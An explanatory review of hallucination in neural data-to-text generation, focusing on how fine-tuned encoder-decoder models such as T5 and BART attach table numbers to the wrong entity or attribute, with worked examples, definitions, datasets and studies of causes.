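# Hallucination in neural data-to-text generation: numbers used out of context by fine-tuned sequence-to-sequence models

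## How encoder-decoder models turn tables into text

Data-to-text generation produces descriptions in ordinary language from structured data, such as basketball statistics or the results of an experiment. Older systems worked in stages, with separate modules for selecting the facts, arranging them into sentences and choosing the words. Neural systems do all of this with a single network trained on pairs of tables and human-written texts. Large language models now perform well even without training on such pairs, according to *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026). But much of the research on wrong numbers concerns an earlier kind of system, the fine-tuned encoder-decoder (or sequence-to-sequence) model, which takes one sequence of symbols as input and produces another.

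Suadaa, Kamigaito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Table-to-Text Generation with Numerical Reasoning*, collected about 1,300 tables from papers in computational linguistics, together with the passages in which the papers discuss them. They named the collection numericNLG. One of its tables is small enough to follow through every step:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee et al. (2018) | 86.2 | 83.7 | 84.9 |
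| Our full model | 89.6 | 82.2 | 85.7 |

The table compares two programs for mention detection, the task of finding phrases in a text that refer to a person or thing. Precision is the percentage of the phrases a program picks out that are real mentions. Recall is the percentage of real mentions that it finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The new model has higher precision and F1, but its recall is 1.5 points lower. Its creators report the two improvements but say little about the lower recall, remarking that the model "can still find a reasonable number of mentions".

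*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) treats a table as a set of records, each with an entity, an attribute (called a type in the paper) and a value. The example holds six records, including (Lee et al. (2018), recall, 83.7). A sentence that uses 83.7 is true only if it links the number to both its entity and its attribute.

### From table to string

T5 and BART, the two encoder-decoder models that come up most often in this research, accept only text as input. The table therefore has to become one string, a step known as linearisation. Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Reason for Text Generation from Scientific Tables*, used special markers for the start of a row, the start of a cell and the start of the caption. If a double bar stands for a new row and a single bar for each further cell, the example (without its caption) becomes:

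`|| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 || Lee et al. (2018) | 86.2 | 83.7 | 84.9 || Our full model | 89.6 | 82.2 | 85.7`

In the table, 82.2 is in the column headed "Recall". When the table is flattened into a string, seven other cells separate the number from its header, and the only sign that the number and header belong together is that each is the third cell of its row.

Other linearisations state the connection explicitly. Suadaa and colleagues compared four linearisations. The plainest lists the row names, then the metrics, then the values, which loses the relation between rows and columns. A second fills in a template, producing text such as "prec. of model our full model is 89.6". Both contain values only for the row that annotators had marked as the subject of the description. The network never receives the figures for Lee et al., so the input does not show which model has the higher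 recall. The other two linearisations add results that a program calculates beforehand, including the statement that Lee et al. has the largest recall.

A tokeniser then cuts the string into tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, gave T5 a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces. Word-piece vocabularies like this split numbers inconsistently. T5's tokeniser splits 768 into 7 and 68, according to *Towards Robust Numerical Question Answering* (2022). In an example from *BioT5+* (2024), 1024 might become 10 and 24, while 2048 might become 2, 0 and 48. More recent model families split numbers more regularly. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen uses one token per digit, and newer Llama versions have a token for every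 number of up to three digits.

T5 often has to write a number in several pieces. All six figures in the example begin with an 8. If the tokeniser separates that digit, the first piece is the same whichever cell the model is copying, and the choice of cell depends on the next piece.

### Encoder, attention and decoder

T5 and BART are versions of the Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The encoder turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors layer by layer, so the vector for 83.7 can take in information about its row name, its column header and the cells around it. The decoder writes the output one token at a time, and at each step it receives everything it has written so far.

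Attention is the operation that lets one position in a sequence draw on others. The position that needs information supplies a query vector, and every position it can draw on supplies a key vector and a value vector. ("Value" here is a technical term and has nothing to do with the values in a table.) The network takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by the square root of the keys' length, d_k. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

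Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Suppose the decoder has just written "Lee et al. reach a recall of", and the attention scores for the cells 83.7, 82.2 and 86.2 are 2, 1 and 0. Ignoring the rest of the input, softmax gives these cells weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the next layer receives a mixture of all three, mostly 83.7. Every position in the decoder can attend to every position in the input, and the weights vary continuously, with no hard rule that selects one cell and excludes the others. The network runs several of these operations in parallel, eight in the original Transformer and twelve in the baseline T5, so one may blur a distinction that another preserves.

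Attention by itself ignores order, so the network also needs information about position. T5 adds a learned number to each attention score, based on how far apart the two tokens are. A single layer treats all distances beyond 128 tokens alike, although later layers can combine information to distinguish longer distances. This limit hardly matters in a two-row table, but in a table with hundreds of cells, a column header can easily be farther than that from the figures below it.

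At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the simplest policy is to take the most probable one. Beam search instead keeps several unfinished texts, extends each by a token and retains those with the highest total probability. Suadaa and colleagues kept five texts at a time, as Lebret, Grangier and Auli had in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (2016).

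### What training rewards

The network learns by adjusting its parameters so that the human-written descriptions become more probable. For a linearised table x and a target description of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, training maximises

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the human writer's next token, given the table and the writer's earlier tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, whether the token is "the" or the last piece of 83.7.

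No term in the sum measures whether a sentence is true of the table. The table affects training only by helping to predict the writer's next word. Lebret and colleagues already recognized this shortcoming in their own loss function, which "does not explicitly penalize the model for generating incorrect facts". It treated a wrong nationality as no worse than a wrong "a" or "the". A model can therefore achieve a low loss and still hallucinate, that is, write statements the table does not support.

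Thirteen hundred tables are also far too few to teach a network English. T5 and BART therefore start with pretraining on large amounts of text, using a task that needs no human labels. Raffel and colleagues took about 750 gigabytes of web text, removed 15% of the tokens, put a marker in each gap and trained T5 to write the missing pieces. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) used 160 gigabytes of news, books, stories and web text. They masked whole spans, shuffled the sentences and trained BART to restore the original document.

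Fine-tuning then continues the training on pairs of tables and descriptions. The objective stays the same, but the input is now a linearised table instead of damaged text. Mihir Kale and Abhinav Rastogi fine-tuned T5 this way in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks* (2020), using three kinds of data, one of which was Wikipedia tables. Moosavi and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of T5, with 220 million and 770 million parameters, and a BART model with 400 million.

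Suadaa and colleagues report the output of their fine-tuned T5 for the example table. This version had no copying mechanism (a component that transfers names and numbers directly from the table into the text), but it received the fullest of the four inputs. According to the output, the full model beats every leading system on both recall and F1. The F1 claim is correct, at least against the one competing system in the table, but the recall claim is wrong, even though the input string contained a sentence naming Lee et al. as the model with the largest recall.

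### Five datasets

A model learns what to write from pairs of data and text, and five datasets of such pairs recur in this field. WikiBio, from Lebret and colleagues, pairs the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies with the first sentence of the article. RotoWire, from Wiseman and colleagues, pairs basketball statistics with game summaries by professional writers. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) sets the task of writing one sentence about a few highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table, and its annotators deleted from the target sentences whatever the table did not support. SciGen, from Moosavi and colleagues, and numericNLG both pair tables from scientific papers with the passages that discuss them.

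| Dataset | Domain | Pairs | Cells per table | Share of numeric cells | Length of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio | Biographies | 728,321 | 17 | 18% | 26 tokens |
| RotoWire | Basketball | 4,900 | 649 | 66% | 337 words |
| ToTTo | Wikipedia, all topics | 136,000 | 87 (median), about 3 highlighted | 33% of highlighted cells | 17 tokens |
| SciGen | Computer science papers | 1,300 (expert-annotated) | 53 | 64% | 116 words |
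| numericNLG | Computational linguistics papers | 1,300 | not reported | not reported | 94 tokens |

The shares of numeric cells and all cell counts except ToTTo's median are based on averages from Moosavi and colleagues. Sizes and text lengths come from each dataset's own paper. The choice of source matters for WikiBio's text length, because Moosavi and colleagues give an average of 97 words, while Lebret and colleagues count 26 tokens in a first sentence.

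WikiBio is the largest of the five and probably the least useful for studying numbers. Few of its cells are numeric, and Lebret and colleagues replaced every number with a placeholder, using a separate one for years. RotoWire has more than 400 numeric cells per game, so a model has many wrong numbers it could copy into any sentence. SciGen and numericNLG have smaller tables, but their descriptions do more than repeat cells. Moosavi and colleagues examined 30 random tables from computer science papers and found that 60% of the descriptions involved arithmetic reasoning, such as comparing two values or finding the largest.

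### What BLEU computes

Researchers usually score a generated text by its similarity to the target description, and the most common score is BLEU. It calculates the proportion of words in the generated text that also occur in the target, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four proportions. A penalty lowers the score of texts that are too short.

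If the target is "our full model achieves higher precision" and the output is "our full model achieves higher recall", five of the six words match, as do four of the five two-word sequences, three of the four three-word sequences and two of the three four-word sequences. The product of these proportions is one third, and its fourth root is 0.76, or 76 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. That is a very high score for a sentence that is false for the example table. Parikh and colleagues raised the same problem with ToTTo, where an output can differ from the target by one word and mean something quite different.

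Real scores are much lower and vary with the task. Parikh and colleagues' best baseline scored 44.0 on ToTTo, where the output is a single sentence and the test set has several targets to compare it with. On numericNLG, where the output is a paragraph, no system that Suadaa and colleagues tested scored above 5.45.

### Where a wrong figure does harm

Moosavi and colleagues suggest that such models could write the results section of a scientific article from its table of experiments. There, the T5 sentence about recall would be a false finding, printed next to the table that contradicts it. The T5 models in *Facts-and-Feelings* (2024) learned from tables that include company income statements. A sentence that gives last year's revenue as this year's can make a decline look like growth. In medicine, a summary that attributes one patient's potassium level to another could lead to the wrong treatment,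 and the figure itself might look ordinary.

Readers cannot be relied on to notice wrong numbers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts assessed AI answers to questions about scholarly papers. Some answers contained invented performance metrics and percentage differences. The experts rarely caught even false citation details, a well-known problem with AI answers, until they had a list of error types to look for. A number from the wrong table row is harder to catch than an invented one because a search of the source will find it.

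Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) reports error rates between 5.71% and 46.04% when reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, cited table values. The models included gpt-oss-20b and the openly available Qwen3 series, whose larger versions tended to make fewer errors. After misquoting a value, a model often repeated the mistake because it relied more on its own earlier text than on the table.

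## What counts as a hallucination and as a number used out of context

Researchers have no settled definition of hallucination. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged generated texts for hallucinations. Definitions varied between the studies, and many left out details such as the instructions for the judges. In the broad sense, a hallucination is any statement that the table does not support. Moosavi and colleagues use "hallucinated" for a narrower group of errors in SciGen. The broad sense suits the study of wrong numbers better because it covers numbers taken from the wrong cell as well as numbers that aren't in the table.

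### Contradicting the table or going beyond it

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the input, and extrinsic if the input neither supports nor contradicts it. Their data-to-text examples come from a generated summary of the Houston Rockets' basketball win over the Denver Nuggets. In the intrinsic example, the input table lists 18 wins and 5 losses for the Rockets, but the summary calls them "The Houston Rockets (18-4)". The extrinsic example is the claim that Houston had won two straight games and six of its last seven. A season record of 18–5 is compatible with that claim but doesn't establish it.

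One sentence can contain both types. The sentence with the wrong record also puts the game on a Saturday, but the example has no column for the day.

An extrinsic hallucination may well be true. Ji and colleagues point out that correct outside information can make a text more useful, although they describe the tolerance for hallucination in data-to-text generation as very low. In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) had annotators mark errors in basketball summaries by neural systems. Some statements, such as claims about a player's ambitions, were impossible or too laborious to check. In principle these could have been true, but in the neural texts they almost always turned out to be false, which supports Ji and colleagues' caution.

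### Defining the out-of-context number

The two types describe how a claim relates to the table. They leave open whether the number in the claim occurs anywhere in that table, and for that a separate definition is necessary. Let R be the table's set of records, and let c be a claim that contains the number n. The number is out of context if two conditions hold:

1. n is the value of at least one record in R.
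2. c does not follow from R (in logical notation, R ⊭ c).

For a simple claim that entity e has the value n for attribute a, the second condition normally means that the table has no record (e, a, n). The number n is in the table, but the claim has the wrong entity, the wrong attribute or both.

In the mention-detection table, the full model has a recall of 82.2 and Lee et al. have a recall of 83.7. The sentence "Our full model reaches 83.7 recall" assigns 83.7 to the wrong entity, and "Lee et al. reach a precision of 83.7" assigns it to the wrong attribute. Both sentences contradict the table, so both are intrinsic hallucinations. An out-of-context number can also be an extrinsic hallucination. If a text gave 83.7 as the accuracy of Lee et al., a reader could not check the claim against the table, because it has no accuracy column.

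An invented number fails the first condition and can't be calculated from the table. A derived number is calculated from table values, correctly or incorrectly. The T5 sentence below paraphrases real system output; the other sentences are constructed.

| Sentence | Is the number in the table? | Does the claim follow? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our full model reaches 83.7 recall | Yes, as the recall of Lee et al. | No | Out-of-context number |
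| Our full model reaches 88.7 recall | No | No | Invented number |
| Our full model beats the leading systems on recall and F1 (fine-tuned T5) | States no number | No: false on recall | False comparison |
| Our full model's recall is 1.5 points lower | No, but 83.7 − 82.2 = 1.5 | Yes | Correct derived number |
| Our full model improves recall by 0.8 points | No, but 85.7 − 84.9 = 0.8 | No | Derived number in a false claim |

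The T5 sentence is a hallucination without a number. A check that looked only at figures would find nothing wrong with it.

The 0.8 in the last row is the difference between the two models' F1 scores, but the generated text uses it for another metric. The number isn't invented, but it doesn't meet the strict definition of an out-of-context number either, because no cell contains it. Anyone counting errors has to decide how to classify such cases.

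"Can be calculated from the table" also needs a limit, since enough arithmetic can produce almost any number. Even 88.7 can be calculated as twice the precision of Lee et al. minus their recall (2 × 86.2 − 83.7), but no reader would take "a recall of 88.7" to mean that. A sensible rule is to accept only the kind of calculation that the claim describes, such as a difference for "improves by" or a count for "three of the five models".

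Omission means leaving out something that the table contains. It is separate from hallucination, and it is unavoidable when the table is long. Thomson and colleagues observe that a 300-word text cannot communicate 1,000 data points, so they treat the choice of facts as content selection and keep it separate from accuracy.

### Wrong name or wrong number?

Thomson and colleagues sort errors by the words an annotator would have to correct. Their main labels are for incorrect names, numbers and other words, and the rest are for context errors, statements that annotators cannot check, and anything else. The labels are easy to understand, but the same mistake can be labelled in two ways.

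Suppose a summary credits Lou Williams with 30 points and six rebounds, but those are Solomon Hill's figures and Williams had 14 points and one rebound. An annotator can either mark the name as wrong and replace it with Hill's, or mark both numbers as wrong and replace them with 14 and 1. Thomson and colleagues asked annotators to choose the option with the fewest errors, which here means marking only the name.

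That rule was hard to apply to a sentence one of the neural systems wrote about a game between the Toronto Raptors and the Miami Heat. The sentence described "Dwyane Dragic", a player who does not exist, as a Raptor with 22 points. One annotator thought it was about Goran Dragić, who scored 22 for the Heat, and marked seven errors. Another thought it was about Williams, who scored 29 for the Raptors, and marked nine. Nothing in the system's output showed which player the sentence was about.

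The two-condition definition applies to the whole claim, so the annotator doesn't have to decide whether the name or the number is wrong. No record links Williams to 30 points, but 30 occurs in the table, so the number is out of context whichever word the annotator marks. A count of "incorrect numbers" under the labels of Thomson and colleagues therefore differs from a count of out-of-context numbers. It can miss the Williams sentence if the annotator marks only the name, and it includes numbers that the system invented.

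Broader labels avoid this problem but give less detail. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three researchers labelled errors as "Incorrect Fact", "Not Checkable", "Misleading" or "Other". The Williams sentence would be labelled "Incorrect Fact", and annotators would not have to decide whether the name or the number was wrong.

### Literally true, but misleading

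Another summary in Thomson and colleagues' collection says that Marc Gasol led the Memphis Grizzlies with 18 points, then continues, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15, but for the opposing team, the Phoenix Suns. After a sentence about Gasol and the Grizzlies, "added" implies that Thomas also played for Memphis.

Thomson and colleagues call this a context error, meaning a word or phrase that leads the reader to a false conclusion because of what surrounds it. Despite the similar name, an out-of-context number is a different kind of error. The Thomas sentence links the number to the correct player and statistic, and only the implication is false. In the Williams sentence the link itself is false, and an annotator would mark it as a wrong name or wrong numbers.

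The line isn't always so clear. A text might read "Our full model reaches a precision of 89.6. Recall climbs to 83.7." The second sentence names no model, and 83.7 is a recall score in the table. But readers will assume the sentence is still about the full model, which makes the claim false. References like this have to be resolved before the definition can be applied, and 83.7 is then out of context. The implication in the Thomas sentence is different, because that sentence states a complete and true claim without it.

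### Small numbers occur everywhere

The first condition is weak when a table is large. Thomson and colleagues print part of the statistics for a 2014 game between the Orlando Magic and Detroit Pistons. In the rows for Orlando's five starting players, the number 5 occurs eight times, including as rebounds, steals, free throws and field goals. The number 25 occurs once, as Nikola Vučević's points. If a summary credited another player with 25 points, Vučević's row would be the obvious source. A wrong "five assists" could come from any of the eight cells, or from none of them.

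Those printed rows cover only seven players and the two team totals, but they contain every whole number from 0 to 9. Under the definition, no one-digit number in a summary of that game could count as invented. The 4 in Ji and colleagues' "(18-4)" example has the same problem. It looks invented because the two teams' rows contain no 4, but in a complete RotoWire table some player will almost certainly have had four rebounds or four assists.

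The figures in the mention-detection table are more distinctive, although they lie close together. There are 81 one-decimal values from 82.0 to 90.0, so a random guess in that range would match one of the table's six figures about 7% of the time. A single match is therefore fairly good evidence that the model took the number from the table, and several matches are much better evidence. With one-digit numbers, a match is hardly evidence at all. The term "out of context" describes the finished text and doesn't imply that the model copied the number.

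### True to the table or true in the world

The definition is based on comparing a text with its table, but one could instead compare the text with the world. Ji and colleagues call consistency with the source "faithfulness" and truth about the world "factuality". Thomson and colleagues use the terms "fidelity to data" and "real-world accuracy", and they asked their annotators to judge real-world accuracy.

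Thomson and colleagues' main reason is that good summaries contain inferences. Suppose the data record that the Grizzlies played at home, but not where. A writer can infer that the game was in Memphis and will nearly always be right, though the league occasionally plays games abroad. The sentence is always an error if judged by fidelity to the data, but if judged by real-world accuracy, it is an error only when the game was played elsewhere. Thomson and colleagues do not want to discourage such inferences, which they see as much of what a text adds to a table or chart.

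They also had practical reasons. People who know basketball can check a fact on a statistics website without asking whether the system had access to it. Outside basketball, a system may draw on several databases, written reports and the internet, so nobody can say exactly what its input was. Reiter (2025), in *defining hallucination is not straightforward*, later objected more generally that almost all academic work treats hallucination as yes-or-no, while the needs of actual readers are messier.

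Checking an out-of-context number against the input table usually gives the same result as checking it against the facts. A box score is a reliable record of a game, so a text that gives a player someone else's points is wrong by either standard. With scientific tables, the two standards can disagree. If the full model had a recall of 83.7 on another dataset in the same paper, "our full model reaches 83.7 recall" might be true of the research but have no support in the table. If a table contains a typing error, a text that repeats it is faithful to the table but false.

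Checking real-world accuracy also requires a source outside the table. Professional basketball has public records of every game. For a new experiment, the table may be the only record, so an outsider can judge the text only by its fidelity to the table.

### Van Deemter's logical categories

Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, argued that existing definitions group together errors that carry different risks. One definition has only two labels. An output contains a hallucination if it does not follow from the input, and an omission if the input does not follow from it. If the input describes a cheap Italian restaurant, "x is a veggie restaurant" and "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" both receive both labels, although only the second contradicts the input. Ji and colleagues' types separate these two sentences, but they group "x is a veggie restaurant" with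 "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", which adds the same unsupported detail but omits nothing.

Van Deemter's solution is to ask about logical consequence in both directions. Does the output follow from the input, and does the input follow from the output? If neither follows, does the input rule the output out? With an input stating that the temperature is above 22°C, the answers look like this:

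| Does the output follow from the input? | Does the input follow from the output? | Example output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Above 22°C | Well matched |
| Yes | No | Above 21°C | Too weak |
| No | Yes | Above 23°C | Too strong |
| No | No | Below 25°C | Logically independent |
| No | No | Below 22°C | Contradiction |

Weak outputs include tautologies, which are true whatever the input, and strong outputs include statements that contradict themselves. Putting tautologies and self-contradictions in their own categories makes seven in total, including the perfect match.

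Van Deemter assumes that an annotator using labels like those of Thomson and colleagues would mark all four imperfect outputs as incorrect numbers. That seems doubtful for "above 21°C", which is true whenever the temperature is above 22°C, so an annotator checking for truth would have no reason to mark it.

The categories make the second condition for an out-of-context number precise, but they cannot replace the first. If each model has only one recall score, the table contradicts "our full model reaches 83.7 recall", the claim with the invented 88.7, and the claim that T5 has the highest recall. All three therefore fall into the same logical category, and we can tell the misplaced number from the invented one only by checking whether each appears in the table's cells.

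Van Deemter's analysis also has difficulty with selective texts. Under it, the correct sentence "our full model reaches 82.2 recall" is too weak, because it leaves out the table's five other figures. Van Deemter acknowledges that the analysis applies in full only if a system is supposed to express everything in its input. A summary should still follow from its source, but it need not convey everything in the source. Game reports and discussions of experimental results are selective in the same way.

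Another limitation is that it isn't always clear whether a sentence follows from the data, as with "It's a warm day" and a temperature above 22°C. Classical logic also takes no account of subject matter, so "The cat is on the mat" falls into the same category as "x is a veggie restaurant". Van Deemter wants annotators to consider what a sentence implies as well as what it states, which would make the Thomas sentence a hallucination. Texts can also mislead by omission. A description of the mention-detection table that reported only precision and F1 would be true, but it could lead a reader to think that the new model was better on every measure.

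The seven categories do not depend on whether a text is true in the world, but truth became relevant again when van Deemter and colleagues began a pilot study with commercial advertisements. Some of the texts contained claims that did not follow from the input, such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere". The researchers encouraged annotators not to mark these claims as errors, because they would be hard to prove false in court.

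### Can people apply the definitions?

Annotators can disagree about hallucination even when the question is simple. For *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition in detecting hallucinations, annotators judged whether the intended meaning supported generated definitions, translations and paraphrases, and they were split on 29% to 32% of the items. Statistics are less open to interpretation because, in Thomson and colleagues' words, "a player either has 30 points or they do not". But some basketball terms are ambiguous. Annotators in that study disagreed about a sentence on the Milwaukee Bucks' "frontcourt" because some people use the word for three players and others for two.

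Van Deemter's categories are more demanding for annotators, who have to judge both whether the text follows from the data and whether the data follow from the text. In *A Logic-Based Approach to Hallucinations in Data-to-Text NLG*, Calò, Mahamood and colleagues (2026), including Van Deemter, tried the categories on two kinds of data-to-text output, with both people and large language models as annotators. They concluded that the framework was applicable, but the results depended considerably on the type of data, and the models' judgments differed from people's.

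Calò's doctoral thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language* (2026), reports that language models showed potential for the task, but human annotators achieved "only low to modest accuracies, depending on the domain". Unlike agreement, accuracy measures how often annotators gave the answer that the researchers considered correct, so annotators who all gave the same wrong answer every time would agree perfectly and score zero. Low accuracy therefore suggests that the categories, though precisely defined, are hard for people to apply to real texts. Identifying an out-of-context number is a smaller task, because the annotator only has to search for the number and judge whether the claim follows from the table, not whether the table follows from the claim.

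## Why models write statements the table does not support

Researchers have concentrated on two causes of hallucination in data-to-text generation. The first is that the human-written descriptions in the training data often contain facts missing from their tables, so a model trained on them learns to add facts too. The second is that the decoder can predict a likely next word from the sentence so far without using the table. These causes are hard to separate because the decoder learns many of its word patterns from the same descriptions.

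### Descriptions that go beyond their tables

A target description diverges from its table when it contains something the table does not. Here is a constructed pair in the style of WikiBio:

`Table: name = Ann Reed | born = 1961 | nationality = American`
`Target: Ann Reed (born 1961) is an American politician.`

Nothing in the table gives an occupation. Suppose the training data contain 100 pairs like this one. After "American", 30 targets continue with "politician" and 15 with "lawyer", 10 end the sentence, and the other 45 name a variety of rarer occupations. If n_w is the number of targets that continue with w, and p_w is the probability the model gives to w, training maximises

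Σ n_w log p_w, where the probabilities p_w add up to 1

The maximum is at p_w = n_w / 100, so the ideal model gives "politician" a probability of 0.30 and ranks the full stop, the only continuation the table supports, third at 0.10. A decoder that always takes the most probable word will call everyone in this group a politician, and it will usually be wrong. A larger network would not help, because the model's probabilities already match the frequencies in its training data.

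Ji and colleagues call divergence between the table and the target text the main cause of hallucination on the data side. It often arises because researchers pair tables with existing texts. Dhingra and colleagues, cited by Ji and colleagues, found that 62% of the first sentences in WikiBio contain information missing from the infobox. Descriptions written for a dataset can diverge too. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) gives an example where the target text calls something a "fun game", an opinion with no basis in the table.

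Fine-tuning can also teach a model to invent figures. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares a language model with versions of it fine-tuned for finance. When the input contained no absolute figures, two fine-tuned versions invented numbers in 96.7% and 90.0% of their outputs, while the original model never did. When the input did contain figures, the version with extra training in numeracy still invented numbers in 85% to 95% of outputs. These results link the invented numbers to fine-tuning, but not necessarily to divergence between the training texts and their inputs. Training texts full of figures might teach a model to write figures even if every figure in them came from the input.

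### Cleaning the restaurant data

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, tested the effect of mismatched training pairs by correcting them. They used E2E, a dataset of about 51,000 restaurant descriptions written by crowd workers. Each input lists up to eight attributes, such as the food, price range and area, and the description is supposed to mention all of them. Up to 40% of the descriptions leave something out or add something. For example, one input places the coffee shop Cotto at the riverside, but a worker wrote that it was in the city centre and didn't mention the price.

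Changing the input to match a faulty description is easier to automate than repairing the description, so the researchers wrote a script that searched each description for phrases expressing an attribute and corrected the input accordingly. For Cotto, it changed the area to the city centre and deleted the price range. In a sample of 200 corrected pairs, 4.2% of the attributes were still wrong, compared with about 16% in the original data by the script's count.

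Dušek and colleagues then trained the same systems on the original and the cleaned data. Their main system, TGen, is an encoder-decoder with attention, built from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one word at a time. They calculated its error rate as the number of missing, added and wrong attributes in its output divided by the number of attributes in the input. On the original test set, cleaning the training data lowered this rate from 15.94% to 0.97%. For a second version of TGen, which reranks candidate outputs by how well they match the input, the rate fell from 4.27% to 0.12%. Cleaning the data therefore helped more than reranking. Cleaning hardly helped a different recurrent system, SC-LSTM, which still had an error rate of 29.37% afterward.

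Missing attributes accounted for 15.77 of the original 15.94 percentage points of error, and added and wrong attributes together for only 0.17. The large improvement is therefore mainly evidence about omissions.

A second experiment, in which the researchers corrected only one kind of mismatch at a time, provides evidence about hallucination. The counts below are averages over five training runs, measured on a cleaned test set with about 11,500 attributes.

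| Training data | Plain TGen: added | Plain: missing | Plain: wrong | Reranked TGen: added | Reranked: missing | Reranked: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39 | 1,136 | 18 | 46 | 415 | 8 |
| Only omissions corrected | 49 | 328 | 30 | 43 | 162 | 11 |
| Only additions corrected | 2 | 1,340 | 3 | 6 | 374 | 2 |
| Fully cleaned | 19 | 151 | 29 | 8 | 83 | 10 |

Dušek and colleagues asked whether each kind of error in the output came from the same kind of error in the training data. Their results for added facts fit this pattern. Correcting the additions in the training data reduced added facts in the output from 39 to 2 in plain TGen and from 46 to 6 in the reranked version, while correcting the omissions made little difference to them. The numbers are small, but they are direct evidence that a model adds facts because its training texts do. Dušek and colleagues concluded that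 their results did not support the pattern, because correcting the omissions produced most of the improvement, but that applies to the total number of errors, most of which were omissions.

Full cleaning did not reduce wrong values, the E2E error most similar to a wrong figure in a table. In plain TGen they increased, perhaps partly because a model that mentions more attributes has more chances to get one wrong. The cleaned training data also contained 8,362 distinct inputs, up from 4,862, so some of the overall improvement could come from more varied data. Dušek and colleagues thought the data's accuracy mattered more, but left separating the two effects to future work.

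The task also makes omissions common. A restaurant description should cover every attribute, and the test inputs averaged 6.9 attributes, compared with 5.5 in training. Dušek and colleagues note that researchers studying sports reports, which are meant to cover only some of the data, mostly find hallucinations rather than omissions.

Mahapatra and Garain later studied divergence in newer models, fine-tuning T5 and two families of larger models, BLOOM and Llama 2, on three datasets. They sorted the test items by how few words the table and the target had in common, and every model did worse on the most divergent items. Scores for closeness to the target were bound to fall on these items, since no model can guess facts that only the target contains. A score that compares the output only with the table also fell, but these items may be harder to describe. Because the training data stayed the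 same, the experiment doesn't show what the models learned from divergence in that data.

Studies outside data-to-text generation have changed the training targets. In *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025), models that answer customers' questions about products hallucinated less when trained on answers written by a language model than on crowdsourced answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) covers questions that a model answers from memory. Rewriting the training answers to stay closer to what the model had already learned raised the share of supported claims on one test from 77.9% to 82.7%. The number of supported claims fell from 7,830 to 6,730, so the model became more reliable partly by making fewer claims.

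### Hallucination with clean targets

If divergence between tables and their target texts were the only cause, clean targets would end hallucination. Parikh and colleagues came close to testing this with the ToTTo dataset. Their annotators deleted unsupported phrases, which changed 85% of the original Wikipedia sentences and cut the average length from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens. One annotator removed the claim that the sprinter Gabriele Becker had won a German under-23 title, since the table listed only international competitions.

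Human evaluators then judged 500 outputs from each of two Transformer models trained on the clean targets. They rated 76.2% of one model's outputs and 73.6% of the other's as faithful, compared with 93.6% of the human-written targets. Some errors were stock phrases. A target about a 1939 rugby match says Western Province lost to Transvaal 17–6, but a model wrote that this was the "first" Currie Cup and that Western Province won 17–6. Parikh and colleagues saw the results as strong evidence that neural models struggle to be faithful even when trained on faithful targets.

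The annotators checked each sentence against the whole table, but the best models received only the highlighted cells, with their headers and some titles, so a target can be supported by the table and still diverge from the model's input. For example, one target refers to the football player Travis Kelce's "last collegiate season", which a reader can work out from the full table but not from a single row. In a sample of 100 targets, 13 involved comparing rows, columns or cells, and 12 required background information. Giving the model the full table would avoid part of this problem, but it lowered BLEU from 43.9 to 26.8.

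Missing cells can't explain every error, though. One target describes IBM's announcement of small disk drives with capacities of 512 megabytes and 1 gigabyte. The model had the number 512 but treated the capacity as a count, writing that there were "512 microdrive models". A clean target would not teach it to do that.

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, examined when errors occur on ToTTo. They trained a recurrent encoder-decoder and measured its uncertainty about each next word by the entropy of its predictions:

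H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every word v in the vocabulary

Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more words. Human judges rated three groups of outputs, each 5% of the validation set. They rated 99.0% of outputs as faithful in the group with the lowest average entropy, 78.9% in the middle group, and 41.3% in the group with the highest. This doesn't prove that uncertainty causes hallucination, since an unusual table could cause both.

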